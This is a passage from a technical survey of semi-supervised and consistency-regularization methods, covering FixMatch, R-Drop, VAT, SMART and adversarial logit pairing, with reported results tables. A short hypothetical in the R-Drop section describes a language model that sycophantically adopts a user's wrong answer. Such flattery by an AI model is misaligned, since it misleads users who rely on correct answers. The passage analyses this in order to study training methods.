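Ordinary training settings could do as much harm as the wrong augmentation. Momentum controls how much of each update carries over into the next, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.999 produced an error rate of 84.33%. Setting weight decay, a penalty on large weights, ten times too high or too low could raise the error rate by ten percentage points or more.

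### What the threshold does

The threshold trades the number of pseudo-labels against their accuracy. Sohn and colleagues measured both at the end of training:

| Threshold | Unlabelled images that pass | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 5.40% | 5.87% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
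| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

The lowest threshold raised the test error by just over 1.5 points, and Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. This seems right for low thresholds, but going from 0.95 to 0.99 cut the share of wrong pseudo-labels by about 40% without reducing the test error. The test set has 10,000 images, so a difference of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance, and any threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 looks about equally good.

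Nearly every image passes by the end of training, whatever the threshold, so the threshold must have most of its effect earlier, when the network is less confident and its predictions are less reliable. The best value also depends on the data. Sohn and colleagues used 0.7 for ImageNet with 10% of the labels.

One objection to confidence thresholds is that they discard the examples a model could learn most from. Wallin and colleagues argue that on difficult datasets FixMatch trains mainly on the easier images. Their method adds a second consistency term that compares the network's internal features on the two views of every image, regardless of confidence. Compared with FixMatch, it lowered the error rate on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels from 23.18% to 21.69%, but raised it on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels from 11.39% to 14.02% and on house numbers with 40 labels from 7.65% to 16.50%.

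A later method, SoftMatch, keeps all the images but gives uncertain ones less weight. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) points out that in both methods a single model assesses its own predictions, so a wrong pseudo-label can still receive a high weight, especially early in training. A confidence threshold is therefore a weaker safeguard than an outside judgement of the target, such as prompt filtering in safety training.

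### Confirmation bias

Arazo and colleagues tracked how confident a network was in its wrong predictions during training. After each pass through the data, they computed the average cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's predictions on the images it misclassified. With ten classes, this average is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ if the predicted probabilities are spread evenly, and it rises as they concentrate on fewer classes. With plain pseudo-labelling it rose sharply during training, which means the network's wrong predictions became more confident.

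They tested their two remedies, a minimum number of labelled images per batch (here 16 out of 100) and the blending of pairs of images, separately and together. The blending, called mixup, applies to the labels too, so that a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog has the target (0.7, 0.3) and complete certainty is no longer the right answer. The error rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
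|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With 500 labels, neither remedy was enough alone, and how well the combination worked depended on the type of network. On the type that Sohn and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the error rate with both remedies was 29.50%. Arazo and colleagues reduced it to 10.94% by adding dropout and random colour changes.

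Early mistakes are especially harmful because later training builds on them. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that more accurate pseudo-labels at the start led to better final performance. FixMatch's results with one labelled image per class are consistent with this. Sohn and colleagues drew four random sets of ten images and trained four models on each. Accuracy ranged from 48.58% to 85.32%, with a median of 64.28%, but it varied less among models trained on the same set. For example, all four models trained on the first set scored between 61% and 67%.

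FixMatch tested whether some labelled images were better examples than others. The experiment used an existing ranking of the training images from most to least typical of their class, divided into eight groups. Labels from the most typical group gave a median accuracy of 78%, and those from the middle of the ranking gave 65%. With the least typical images, training failed even though every label was correct, and accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. An unusual picture of a dog probably has too little in common with other pictures of dogs for the first pseudo-labels to be right. The ranking came from models trained with all the labels, so the experiment explains the variation but does not offer a practical way to choose images.

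### Distribution alignment

A network that leans towards one class produces too many pseudo-labels for it, which makes it lean further. Distribution alignment, a technique from an earlier method called ReMixMatch, corrects each target by comparing how often the network predicts each class with how often the class occurs among the labels:

$$\tilde q = \text{Normalize}\!\left(q \times \frac{p(y\mid\text{labelled data})}{p_\theta(y\mid\text{unlabelled data})}\right)$$

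The denominator is a running average of the network's predictions on unlabelled images, and normalizing makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose half the labels are cats and half are dogs, but the network's recent predictions average 70% cat. Alignment multiplies each cat probability by 0.5/0.7 and each dog probability by 0.5/0.3, then rescales them to sum to 1. A cat probability of 0.97 on a weak view drops to 0.93 and no longer passes the 0.95 threshold, while a dog probability of 0.93 rises to 0.97 and now passes. The correction gets stronger as the imbalance grows, so it also works against the network giving the same answer for every input. Arazo and colleagues used a related penalty because, early in training, their network tended to predict the same class for everything.

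Distribution alignment made the most difference when labels were scarce. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, it cut FixMatch's error rate from 49.95% to 40.14%, below ReMixMatch's 44.28%. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, it cut the error rate by about two points, to 9.47%. On ImageNet with 1% of the labels, FixMatch did not train well without alignment but reached 32.9% accuracy with it.

The technique assumes that each class is as common in the unlabelled data as in the labelled data. If 70% of the unlabelled animals really are cats, the network in the example had the right proportions, and alignment would push it towards labelling some cats as dogs.

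### Unequal gains across classes

A model can predict every class equally often and still be much better at some than at others. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, studied who gains from semi-supervised training. For each class or group they computed a benefit ratio:

$$\text{BR} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{baseline}}$ is the accuracy after training on the few labels alone, $a_{\text{semi}}$ is the accuracy after adding unlabelled data, and $a_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy with every example labelled. If unlabelled data raises a class's accuracy from 60% to 80% and full labelling would give 90%, the class's benefit ratio is 20/30, or about 0.67. A negative ratio means the unlabelled data lowered accuracy on that class.

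In tests of UDA and two related methods, MixMatch and MixText, on images and text, classes that started with higher accuracy generally had higher benefit ratios, even when all classes had the same number of examples. In one run of MixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 185 labels, accuracy on cars improved steadily, while accuracy on dogs started low and got worse. The tests did not include FixMatch, but it uses the same kind of target.

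The reason is again the quality of the pseudo-labels. Zhu and colleagues analysed a simplified procedure in which one model trains on the labels and a second trains on the first one's predictions. In their upper limit on the final error, the main source of inequality is the first model's error multiplied by the unlabelled share of the data. If the first model is wrong on 5% of cars and 40% of dogs, the second starts with eight times the rate of wrong targets for dogs, and consistency training makes its predictions on augmented copies match those targets.

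This matters most when the groups are people. Zhu and colleagues trained models to detect toxicity in online comments with 400 labels. They split comments that mentioned different races into eight groups by race and toxicity, and three groups had negative benefit ratios. Balancing both the labelled and unlabelled data reduced this to one group, and also doubling the number of labels reduced it to none. Pre-training does not necessarily remove the problem, since *Erasing the Bias* (2024) notes that pre-trained models can have their own biases between classes from imbalances in their training data.

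### Unlabelled data from other classes

In most benchmarks the unlabelled images come from the same classes as the labelled ones, because researchers make them by deleting labels from a complete dataset. Unlabelled data collected elsewhere may include other classes. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of this mismatch using the six animal classes of CIFAR-10, with 400 labels for each. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and the experiment varied how many of those four were among the six animal classes.

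When enough of the unlabelled images came from classes missing from the labelled data, adding them gave worse results than using none. A classifier trained to recognise only six animals has to label a truck as one of them, and consistency training can then reinforce the wrong label. Oliver and colleagues did not retune the methods for each mixture, and they say retuning might have narrowed the gap.

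FixMatch can tolerate some mismatch between labelled and unlabelled data. The STL-10 dataset has 5,000 labelled images and 100,000 unlabelled ones, some of which belong to none of its ten classes. With 1,000 labels, FixMatch still reduced the error rate from 19.86% to 5.17%. The confidence threshold may help by excluding unfamiliar images, but only if the network is unsure about them.

### Semi-supervised learning and pre-trained models

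Oliver and colleagues also found that semi-supervised learning helped less than it had appeared to. When they tuned the supervised baseline as carefully as the Π-model, the Π-model reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 20.26% to 16.37%, a much smaller gain than Laine and Aila had reported. They then pre-trained the same network on downsized ImageNet images and fine-tuned it on only the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Its error rate was 12.09%, compared with 13.13% for their best semi-supervised method. When they removed ImageNet classes similar to those in CIFAR-10, the error rate was 12.91%, so overlap explained only part of the advantage.

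Much stronger pre-trained models are now available, and the comparison has become harder for FixMatch. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them, CLIP and DINOv2, on their six harder datasets with two different numbers of labels each. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The average accuracies over the 12 settings were:

| Training | CLIP | DINOv2 |
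|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| SoftMatch | 59.7% | 50.2% |
| Pseudo-labels from several models | 60.5% | 61.2% |

The worst case was a task of judging distances in driving scenes, with four possible answers and five labelled examples of each. DINOv2 reached 46.7% accuracy when trained on the labelled examples alone and 14.8% with FixMatch. Starting from a better model did not prevent a drop in accuracy. On the same task with ten labelled examples per answer, Zhang and colleagues first trained a model on those examples to 54.0% accuracy, then applied SoftMatch, which lowered it to 50.1%.

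The last row of the table shows their own method. They fine-tune CLIP and DINOv2 in two ways each, have the four models vote on every unlabelled image, and train a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on the averaged votes. They use no threshold and only one round of pseudo-labelling. Unlabelled data is evidently still useful, but the targets come from several models that make different mistakes, and those targets stay fixed while the new model trains.

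Poor hyperparameters do not fully explain FixMatch's results. *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used the same six datasets and chose the best hyperparameters for every method by looking at the test results, which no real user could do. FixMatch still beat training on labels alone in only four of the 12 settings, and SoftMatch in eight. *AgentSSL* also tested semi-supervised programs written by AI agents, the best of which outperformed every human-designed method in eight settings. The best program for grading eye disease compared each image with labelled examples using DINOv2's unchanged features, without training a classifier, and took into account that the grades run from mild to severe.

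Results in more specialised fields are mixed. *μMatch* (2026) applied several methods to finding cell structures in electron microscope images. With pre-trained models, Mean Teacher and the newer UniMatch v2 gave the best results, but FixMatch was worse than training on the labels alone in every case. *S5* (2025), a project on satellite and aerial images, chose FixMatch for large-scale training. FixMatch needed the least compute of the methods tested, and their differences in accuracy shrank as the amount of data grew. Models that skipped the earlier pre-training did poorly, probably because too many of their pseudo-labels were wrong.

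Newer methods also treat confidence less rigidly. *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) sorts unlabelled images into three confidence ranges and trains a separate LoRA module on each. Confident images get a pseudo-label, as in FixMatch. Images in the middle range get the full set of predicted probabilities as a target. For the least confident images, the loss is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the top guess, so training only lowers $p$. The finished classifier uses only the module trained on confident images, which keeps gradients from doubtful targets out of the weights that matter most.

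Choosing between these methods also requires labels. Oliver and colleagues used a standard inequality to estimate how many. With $n$ labelled validation examples, the measured accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true accuracy with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. To be 95% sure of the accuracy to within one point, you need about 18,400 validation examples, far more than the number of labelled training examples in these experiments. Lin and colleagues found that choosing among the human-designed methods without labels gave accuracy 2 to 43 points lower than the best available choice. When their measure of success was unreliable, it was often better to use half the labels to choose a program and the other half for training.

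## R-Drop and agreement between dropout passes

UDA and FixMatch use consistency to learn from unlabelled data. R-Drop (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adds a consistency term to ordinary training, where every example has a label. It runs the same unchanged text or image through the network twice and compares the two predictions, which differ only because dropout switches off different parts of the network each time.

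### Dropout and the gap between training and testing

Dropout is a common way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets a random subset of the network's units to zero, often 10% to 50% of them, and scales up the others so that the average output stays the same. Each step therefore trains a different sub-network, and no unit can rely on another always being present. At test time, dropout is off and the whole network makes the prediction.

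This creates a mismatch, because training measures the loss of the sub-networks rather than the whole network. Suppose a unit adds 2 to the score of the correct one of two classes, and dropout removes it half the time. During training the unit adds either 4 or 0, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.98 or 0.50, which averages 0.74. The whole network always adds 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The average score is the same in both cases, but probability is not linear in the score, so the average probability differs.

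Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016) tried to reduce this gap in *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* by penalising the difference between a sub-network's prediction and the whole network's. In *Fraternal Dropout*, Żołna, Arpit and colleagues (2017) compared two random sub-networks instead. They proved that the expected squared difference between the two predictions is twice the variance of the prediction across dropout patterns, so the penalty reduces how much the output depends on which units are dropped. R-Drop also compares two random sub-networks, but it uses their final probabilities, whereas fraternal dropout uses their raw scores.

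### The R-Drop loss

Each labelled example $(x, y)$ goes through the network twice with different dropout, which gives two predictions $P_1$ and $P_2$. The loss is

$$-\log P_1(y\mid x) - \log P_2(y\mid x) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[\text{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P_2) + \text{KL}(P_2\,\|\,P_1)\Big]$$

The first two terms are the supervised loss on each pass. The last term is α times the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. As in the Π-model, there is no stop-gradient, so the gradient of this term flows through both predictions.

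Take a photograph of a cat for which the two passes predict (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). The divergence from the first to the second is about 0.19, as before, and from the second to the first it is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx -0.235 + 0.458 \approx 0.22$$

The average is about 0.21. The table compares this pair of predictions with two pairs that agree perfectly:

| Predictions of the two passes | Supervised loss | Average KL | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 5 |
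|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.92 | 0.21 | 1.12 | 1.96 |
| (0.5, 0.5) twice | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| (0.8, 0.2) twice | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Liang and colleagues also proved a bound on the mismatch between training and testing. If the average divergence between sub-networks is at most ε, the loss of the whole network differs from the average loss of the sub-networks by at most $c\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $c$ is a constant. The proof covers only a linear model with normalised weights, so the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

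### Why R-Drop does not collapse

With α at 5, predicting (0.5, 0.5) twice has a lower loss than the pair that disagrees, but agreeing on the correct answer has an even lower loss at any α. Every example has a label that both passes have to predict, so a constant answer is the best solution only if every label is the same.

R-Drop trains only on labelled examples, so it needs no stop-gradient, slow-moving teacher or confidence threshold to prevent collapse. A wrong prediction on one pass pulls the other pass towards it, but the label pulls both back. FixMatch, whose targets were mostly the network's own guesses, sometimes collapsed despite its few labels. Żołna and colleagues kept the consistency weight constant from the start of training and still did not see the degenerate solution that Laine and Aila had encountered. They attribute this to the labels.

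### Results

Liang and colleagues tested R-Drop on 18 datasets. They trained Transformers from scratch for translation and language modelling, and fine-tuned pre-trained models for the other tasks.

| Task and measure | Model | Baseline | R-Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, eight small datasets (BLEU) | Transformer | 32.44 | 34.68 |
| English to German, WMT14 (BLEU) | Transformer | 29.12 | 30.91 |
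| English to French, WMT14 (BLEU) | Transformer | 42.69 | 43.95 |
| Language understanding, GLUE (average score) | BERT-base | 82.85 | 84.06 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 88.93 | 89.73 |
| Summarization, CNN/Daily Mail (ROUGE-1) | BART | 44.16 | 44.51 |
| Language modelling, Wikitext-103 (perplexity) | Transformer | 26.62 | 24.94 |
| | Adaptive Input Transformer | 18.87 | 18.07 |
| Image classification, CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | ViT-B/16 | 92.64% | 93.29% |
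| | ViT-L/16 | 93.44% | 93.85% |
| Image classification, ImageNet (accuracy) | ViT-B/16 | 83.97% | 84.38% |
| | ViT-L/16 | 85.15% | 85.57% |

BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure overlap with a human translation or summary. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

R-Drop improved every score in the table, and the two WMT14 results were records at the time. The gains were largest in translation, particularly on small datasets of about 170,000 sentence pairs, where an ordinary Transformer soon overfits. Gains were well under a point for image classification and summarization, where the models had already learned from a lot of other data. One would expect this pattern from a method that works mainly by preventing overfitting.

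Other groups have had mixed success in reproducing the gains. *Bi-SimCut* (2022) reran R-Drop on WMT14 and got lower BLEU scores than the original paper reported, possibly because the text was prepared differently. *HIT at SemEval-2022 Task 2* (2022), an entry in an idiom detection competition, reports beating its baseline by 2.17 points when the training data had no examples of the tested idioms and by 1.07 points when it had one example of each.

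### Ablations and cost

Most of the ablations used German-to-English translation, with a dropout rate of 0.3:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.64 |
| Two passes without the KL term | 34.93 |
| R-Drop, α = 1 | 36.05 |
| R-Drop, α = 3 | 36.85 |
| R-Drop, α = 5 | 37.25 |
| R-Drop, α = 7 | 37.20 |
| R-Drop, α = 10 | 36.95 |
| R-Drop with three passes | 37.30 |
| R-Drop with a dropout rate of 0.5 | 36.48 |

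The second row shows that seeing each example twice per step accounts for only 0.3 of the 2.6-point gain, so nearly all of the gain comes from making the two passes agree. A third pass added almost nothing. Liang and colleagues also tried different dropout rates for the two passes, and results stayed strong as long as both rates were between 0.3 and 0.5. Applying the KL term only every second, fifth or tenth step made training faster at first, but the model then overfitted. A single R-Drop model beat the combined predictions of six ordinary Transformers, which scored 36.92.

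The best α depends heavily on the task. On MNLI, a GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-base scored 84.48 with α at 0.5, 83.44 at 1 and 82.27 at 1.5, compared with 83.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. An α of 1 therefore lowered accuracy, though it is only a fifth of the best value for translation. Even when labels prevent collapse, the consistency term can interfere with learning the task. Other settings also matter, since the main MNLI result with R-Drop was 85.5, about a point above the best score in this ablation.

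The second pass roughly doubles the computation per example during training and adds nothing at test time. An R-Drop step took about 10 milliseconds, compared with 9 for an ordinary step on twice as many different examples. R-Drop also needs more steps. With equal computation per step, it was behind ordinary training after an hour (33.61 BLEU against 34.18), slightly ahead after 90 minutes (34.91 against 34.54) and still improving after five hours, at 36.39.

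### Later use with language models

R-Drop's gains have been much smaller in fine-tuning with LoRA. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Meets Dropout under a Unified Framework*, found the best places to apply dropout in RoBERTa-large and then added R-Drop's KL term. The average over four language tasks rose from 91.78 to 92.01, and on most tasks the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Training took about 50% longer, even though their version computed gradients for only one of the two passes. Their complete method also improved the larger LLaMA2-7B by 1.8 points on one task and 0.7 on another, but they did not test how much of this came from the KL term.

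Zha, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar term in *CD-LoRA*, a method for fine-tuning on several tasks at once. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised average accuracy over five tasks from 88.29% to 88.56% and used 14% more memory. Removing a component that chose between sets of LoRA weights had helped more, raising accuracy by 0.7 points. On a smaller model, the best weight for the consistency term was 0.03, and weights of 0.5 and 1 gave lower accuracy than the baseline.

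Zha and colleagues argue that their term closes the gap between training and testing in LoRA's first matrix. This explanation does not work as stated. Matrix multiplication is linear, so its average output under dropout already equals its output without dropout. Any gap must come from the nonlinear parts of the network.

A gain can also disappear when the rest of the training improves. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) describes a model that finds names, addresses and other personal information in text. R-Drop with α = 1 raised an early version's score by 0.6 points on a seven-language test. With a later training recipe and a twenty-language test, the same setting lowered the score by 0.5 points (95% interval 0.2 to 0.8), and Graehl left it out of the final model.

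A more basic obstacle is that many large language models no longer use dropout. Without it, or some other source of randomness, the two passes are identical and the KL term is always zero. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 when pre-training BERT-base and two models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the models trained without dropout performed best on every measure. The likely reason, given in *Dropout-GRPO* (2026), is that a model trained on enough text has little need for separate protection against overfitting.

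Dropout can be turned back on for fine-tuning, where data is scarcer. However, according to *ALLoRA* (2024), dropout needs many steps before it helps, and in a short LoRA run it mostly adds noise.

### Internal noise and cues in the input

Dropout has a clear advantage over the augmentations in UDA because it leaves the input unchanged, so the correct label cannot change and nobody has to decide which changes are harmless. But this also means that a dropout pattern carries no information about the task, so it cannot teach a model to ignore anything in particular, the way rotated photographs can teach it to ignore orientation.

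Consider a language model that gives the correct answer to a sum with probability 0.9 on a clean prompt, but only 0.1 when the user suggests a wrong answer. Suppose these probabilities are the same under every dropout pattern. R-Drop's KL term is then zero on both prompts, although the model is highly sycophantic. The divergence between the two prompts, treating the outcome as simply right or wrong, is

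$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76$$

Only a method that compares the model's outputs on the two prompts can penalise this difference. The supervised loss would help if the training data included wrong suggestions alongside correct labels. But if the users in the data were usually right, training would reward the model for following their suggestions, and R-Drop would make it follow them more reliably.

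Stability to internal noise is also easy to achieve at test time, since turning off dropout removes that noise. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also removed the other usual source of randomness, word sampling, and language models still answered differently when a question was rephrased. In many cases a model answered at least one version correctly, so it had the knowledge but did not use it consistently.

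An independent test by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) in *ROSE* shows how far accuracy and robustness can diverge. They fine-tuned models on four GLUE tasks and tested them on both the ordinary examples and AdvGLUE, a set of examples that 14 kinds of attack had altered to mislead models. The accuracies for RoBERTa-large, averaged over five runs, were:

| Task | Ordinary examples, baseline | Ordinary examples, R-Drop | Altered examples, baseline | Altered examples, R-Drop |
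|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 96.08% | 96.59% | 56.08% | 53.38% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 85.92% | 85.56% | 61.73% | 66.67% |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 94.58% | 95.01% | 63.38% | 55.95% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 92.09% | 92.35% | 40.60% | 44.80% |

On QNLI, R-Drop raised ordinary accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 7.4 points. On RTE it did the opposite. Averaged over the four tasks, accuracy under attack was almost unchanged, at 55.2% compared with 55.4%. With the smaller RoBERTa-base, this average rose from 24.8% to 31.4%, mostly because of a large gain on QQP. Two methods that train against worst-case perturbations did better on average with both models.

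Disagreement between dropout passes may still be a useful signal. One version of Jiang and colleagues' own method uses the same divergence to choose which weights to update, rather than training the model to reduce it. At each step, it updates only the weights that have little effect on the divergence. Trained this way, RoBERTa-large averaged 63.2% on the altered examples, and its accuracy on the ordinary ones fell slightly.

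Regularization can fail even when the designer knows which cue a model should ignore. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) examined methods that discourage reliance on misleading cues, including some that require the designer to specify the cue in advance. Information about the cue could survive training, especially when the cue was correlated with other input features or with the correct answer, and the model could then keep using it.

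## Adversarial consistency in vision and text

For each example, virtual adversarial training (VAT) computes the small change to the input that would alter the model's current prediction the most, then trains the model to make the same prediction despite that change. R-Drop instead uses random noise, and UDA relies on augmentations chosen by people who know which changes are harmless.

The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, optimised changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Training with random noise gives little protection, because an image has thousands of pixel values and a random change rarely points in the direction the network is most sensitive to.

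### Finding the most harmful small change

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, define the change as

$$r_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon} \text{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid x+r)\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ limits its length and $\hat\theta$ is the network's current weights. Training then lowers the divergence between the prediction on $x$, which a stop-gradient holds fixed, and the prediction on $x+r_{\text{vadv}}$. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the change that does most damage to the probability of the correct label. VAT puts the model's own prediction in place of the label, hence "virtual", so it also works on unlabelled data.

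The usual way to find a harmful change is to follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. That fails here, because the divergence is zero at $r=0$ and cannot go any lower, so its gradient at that point is zero. Directions differ only in how sharply the divergence curves upwards, which a matrix $H$ describes:

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r$$

The most harmful $r$ points along the dominant eigenvector of $H$, the direction of greatest curvature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so $H$ has more than nine million entries. VAT avoids computing it by using power iteration:

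1. Draw a random direction $d$ of length 1.
2. Add the tiny change $\xi d$ to the image, with $\xi = 10^{-6}$, and compute the gradient of the divergence there. Since the gradient at $r=0$ is zero, the result is approximately $\xi H d$.
3. Rescale this vector to length 1 and use it as the new $d$. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat for a better approximation.
4. Set $r = \epsilon d$.

This works because multiplying a vector by $H$ stretches it most along the dominant eigenvector. Suppose an input has only two values, with curvatures of 10 and 1, and the random direction is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by $H$ gives (6, 0.8), which rescales to about (0.99, 0.13). After this single iteration, the curvature along $d$ has risen from 4.2 to 9.8, close to the maximum of 10. One iteration was also enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error rate was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and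 14.25% with four. Training took at most about three times as much computation as usual.

The semi-supervised error rates were:

| Setting | Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | House numbers, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no augmentation | Random changes | 18.56% | 8.41% |
| | VAT | 14.87% | 6.83% |
| Larger network, light augmentation | Π-model | 12.36% | 4.82% |
| | Temporal ensembling | 12.16% | 4.42% |
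| | VAT | 11.36% | 5.42% |
| | VAT with an entropy term | 10.55% | 3.86% |

The entropy term penalises predictions that spread probability over several classes, much as sharpening does in UDA. Without the entropy term, VAT performed worse than the Π-model on house numbers.

The direction of VAT's changes evidently matters, since its advantage over random changes does not come only from steadier training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients from nine random changes per update. This made the gradients about as steady as VAT's, but the results were still worse. However, VAT chooses directions by the model's sensitivity, without using knowledge of the task, which probably helps explain why it did so much worse than UDA in Xie and colleagues' comparison.

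### Perturbing word embeddings

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, because it is either replaced or not. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) instead applies the change to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. The altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word, so nobody could type it. The paper therefore proposes the method only as a regularizer, not as a defence against attackers.

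It also has its own degenerate solution. The limit $\epsilon$ is fixed, so a network could make every change insignificant by learning very large embeddings. Agreement would then be nearly perfect, but the network would be no less sensitive to words. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

On IMDb, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews, VAT lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random changes to the same word embeddings lowered it to 6.78%. VAT also moved "bad" from the third-closest word to "good" to the 21st. The two words presumably started close together because they fit into the same sentences. When they are close, a small change to the embeddings can reverse the meaning of a review, so training a network to resist small changes pushes them apart.

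VAT raised the error rate on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review excerpts, from 17.9% to 19.1%. The training data consisted of 9,596 labelled excerpts and nearly 8 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the consistency term outweighed the labels, making the model more stable but less accurate. Adding ordinary adversarial training on the labelled excerpts lowered the error rate to 16.6%.

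### SMART

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, adapted the method to fine-tuning pre-trained language models, where a large model can easily overfit a small dataset. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda_s}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta), f(x_i;\theta)\big) + \frac{\mu}{n}\sum_i \ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta), f(x_i;\tilde\theta)\big)$$

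Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the supervised loss, $x_i$ stands for the embeddings of a text, and $\ell_s$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The smoothness term, with weight $\lambda_s$, is close to VAT. The term with weight $\mu$ compares the model's predictions with those of $\tilde\theta$, a running average of its earlier weights. Mean Teacher also uses such an average, but here its purpose is to stop fine-tuning from quickly overwriting what the model learned in pre-training.

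On the GLUE tasks, the gains were largest where training data was scarce. RTE has about 2,500 training examples and MNLI has 393,000:

| Training of BERT-base | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| Smoothness term only | 85.4% | 71.2% |
| Earlier-weights term only | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| Both | 85.6% | 71.2% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two terms complement each other. On RTE, the terms look more like substitutes, since either one alone produced nearly the whole gain. SMART also helped on ANLI, a dataset people wrote to fool language models. When RoBERTa-large was trained on ANLI alone, SMART raised its test accuracy from 51.9% to 56.9%.

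SMART did less well on the later AdvGLUE benchmark. According to *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), SMART raised RoBERTa's average score on the altered examples from 50.2% to 53.7% but lowered BERT's from 33.7% to 30.3%. Both models scored above 85% on the ordinary tasks.

SMART's effect on RoBERTa varied by type of change, so the breakdown is more informative than the average. Accuracy improved by between 1 and 13 points on every kind of word-level change, and by about 5 points on rearranged sentences. On texts with irrelevant additions, such as a random web address, it fell from 41.9% to 40.1%. On four sets of examples from people or hand-written templates, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 1.5. Swapping a word for a similar one is a fairly small move in embedding space, unlike adding a sentence. Robustness to small changes in embeddings seems to carry over much better to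 word swaps than to added text, and wrapping a prompt also adds text.

### Adversarial logit pairing

VAT and SMART were mainly methods for improving ordinary accuracy. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used a consistency term as a defence against attackers. Their starting point was adversarial training, which attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct labels of the attacked images:

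$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of allowed changes. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack searches $S$ for the change that gives the highest loss. It starts at a random point in $S$, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moves back into $S$ if it has left, and repeats.

Adversarial training teaches a model that an attacked picture of a cat still shows a cat, but not that it is nearly the same picture as the original. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds this information by comparing logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. For a batch of $m$ images $x^{(i)}$ and their attacked copies $\tilde x^{(i)}$, the loss is

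$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x^{(i)};\theta)-f(\tilde x^{(i)};\theta)\big\|_2^2$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy on both the original and attacked images.

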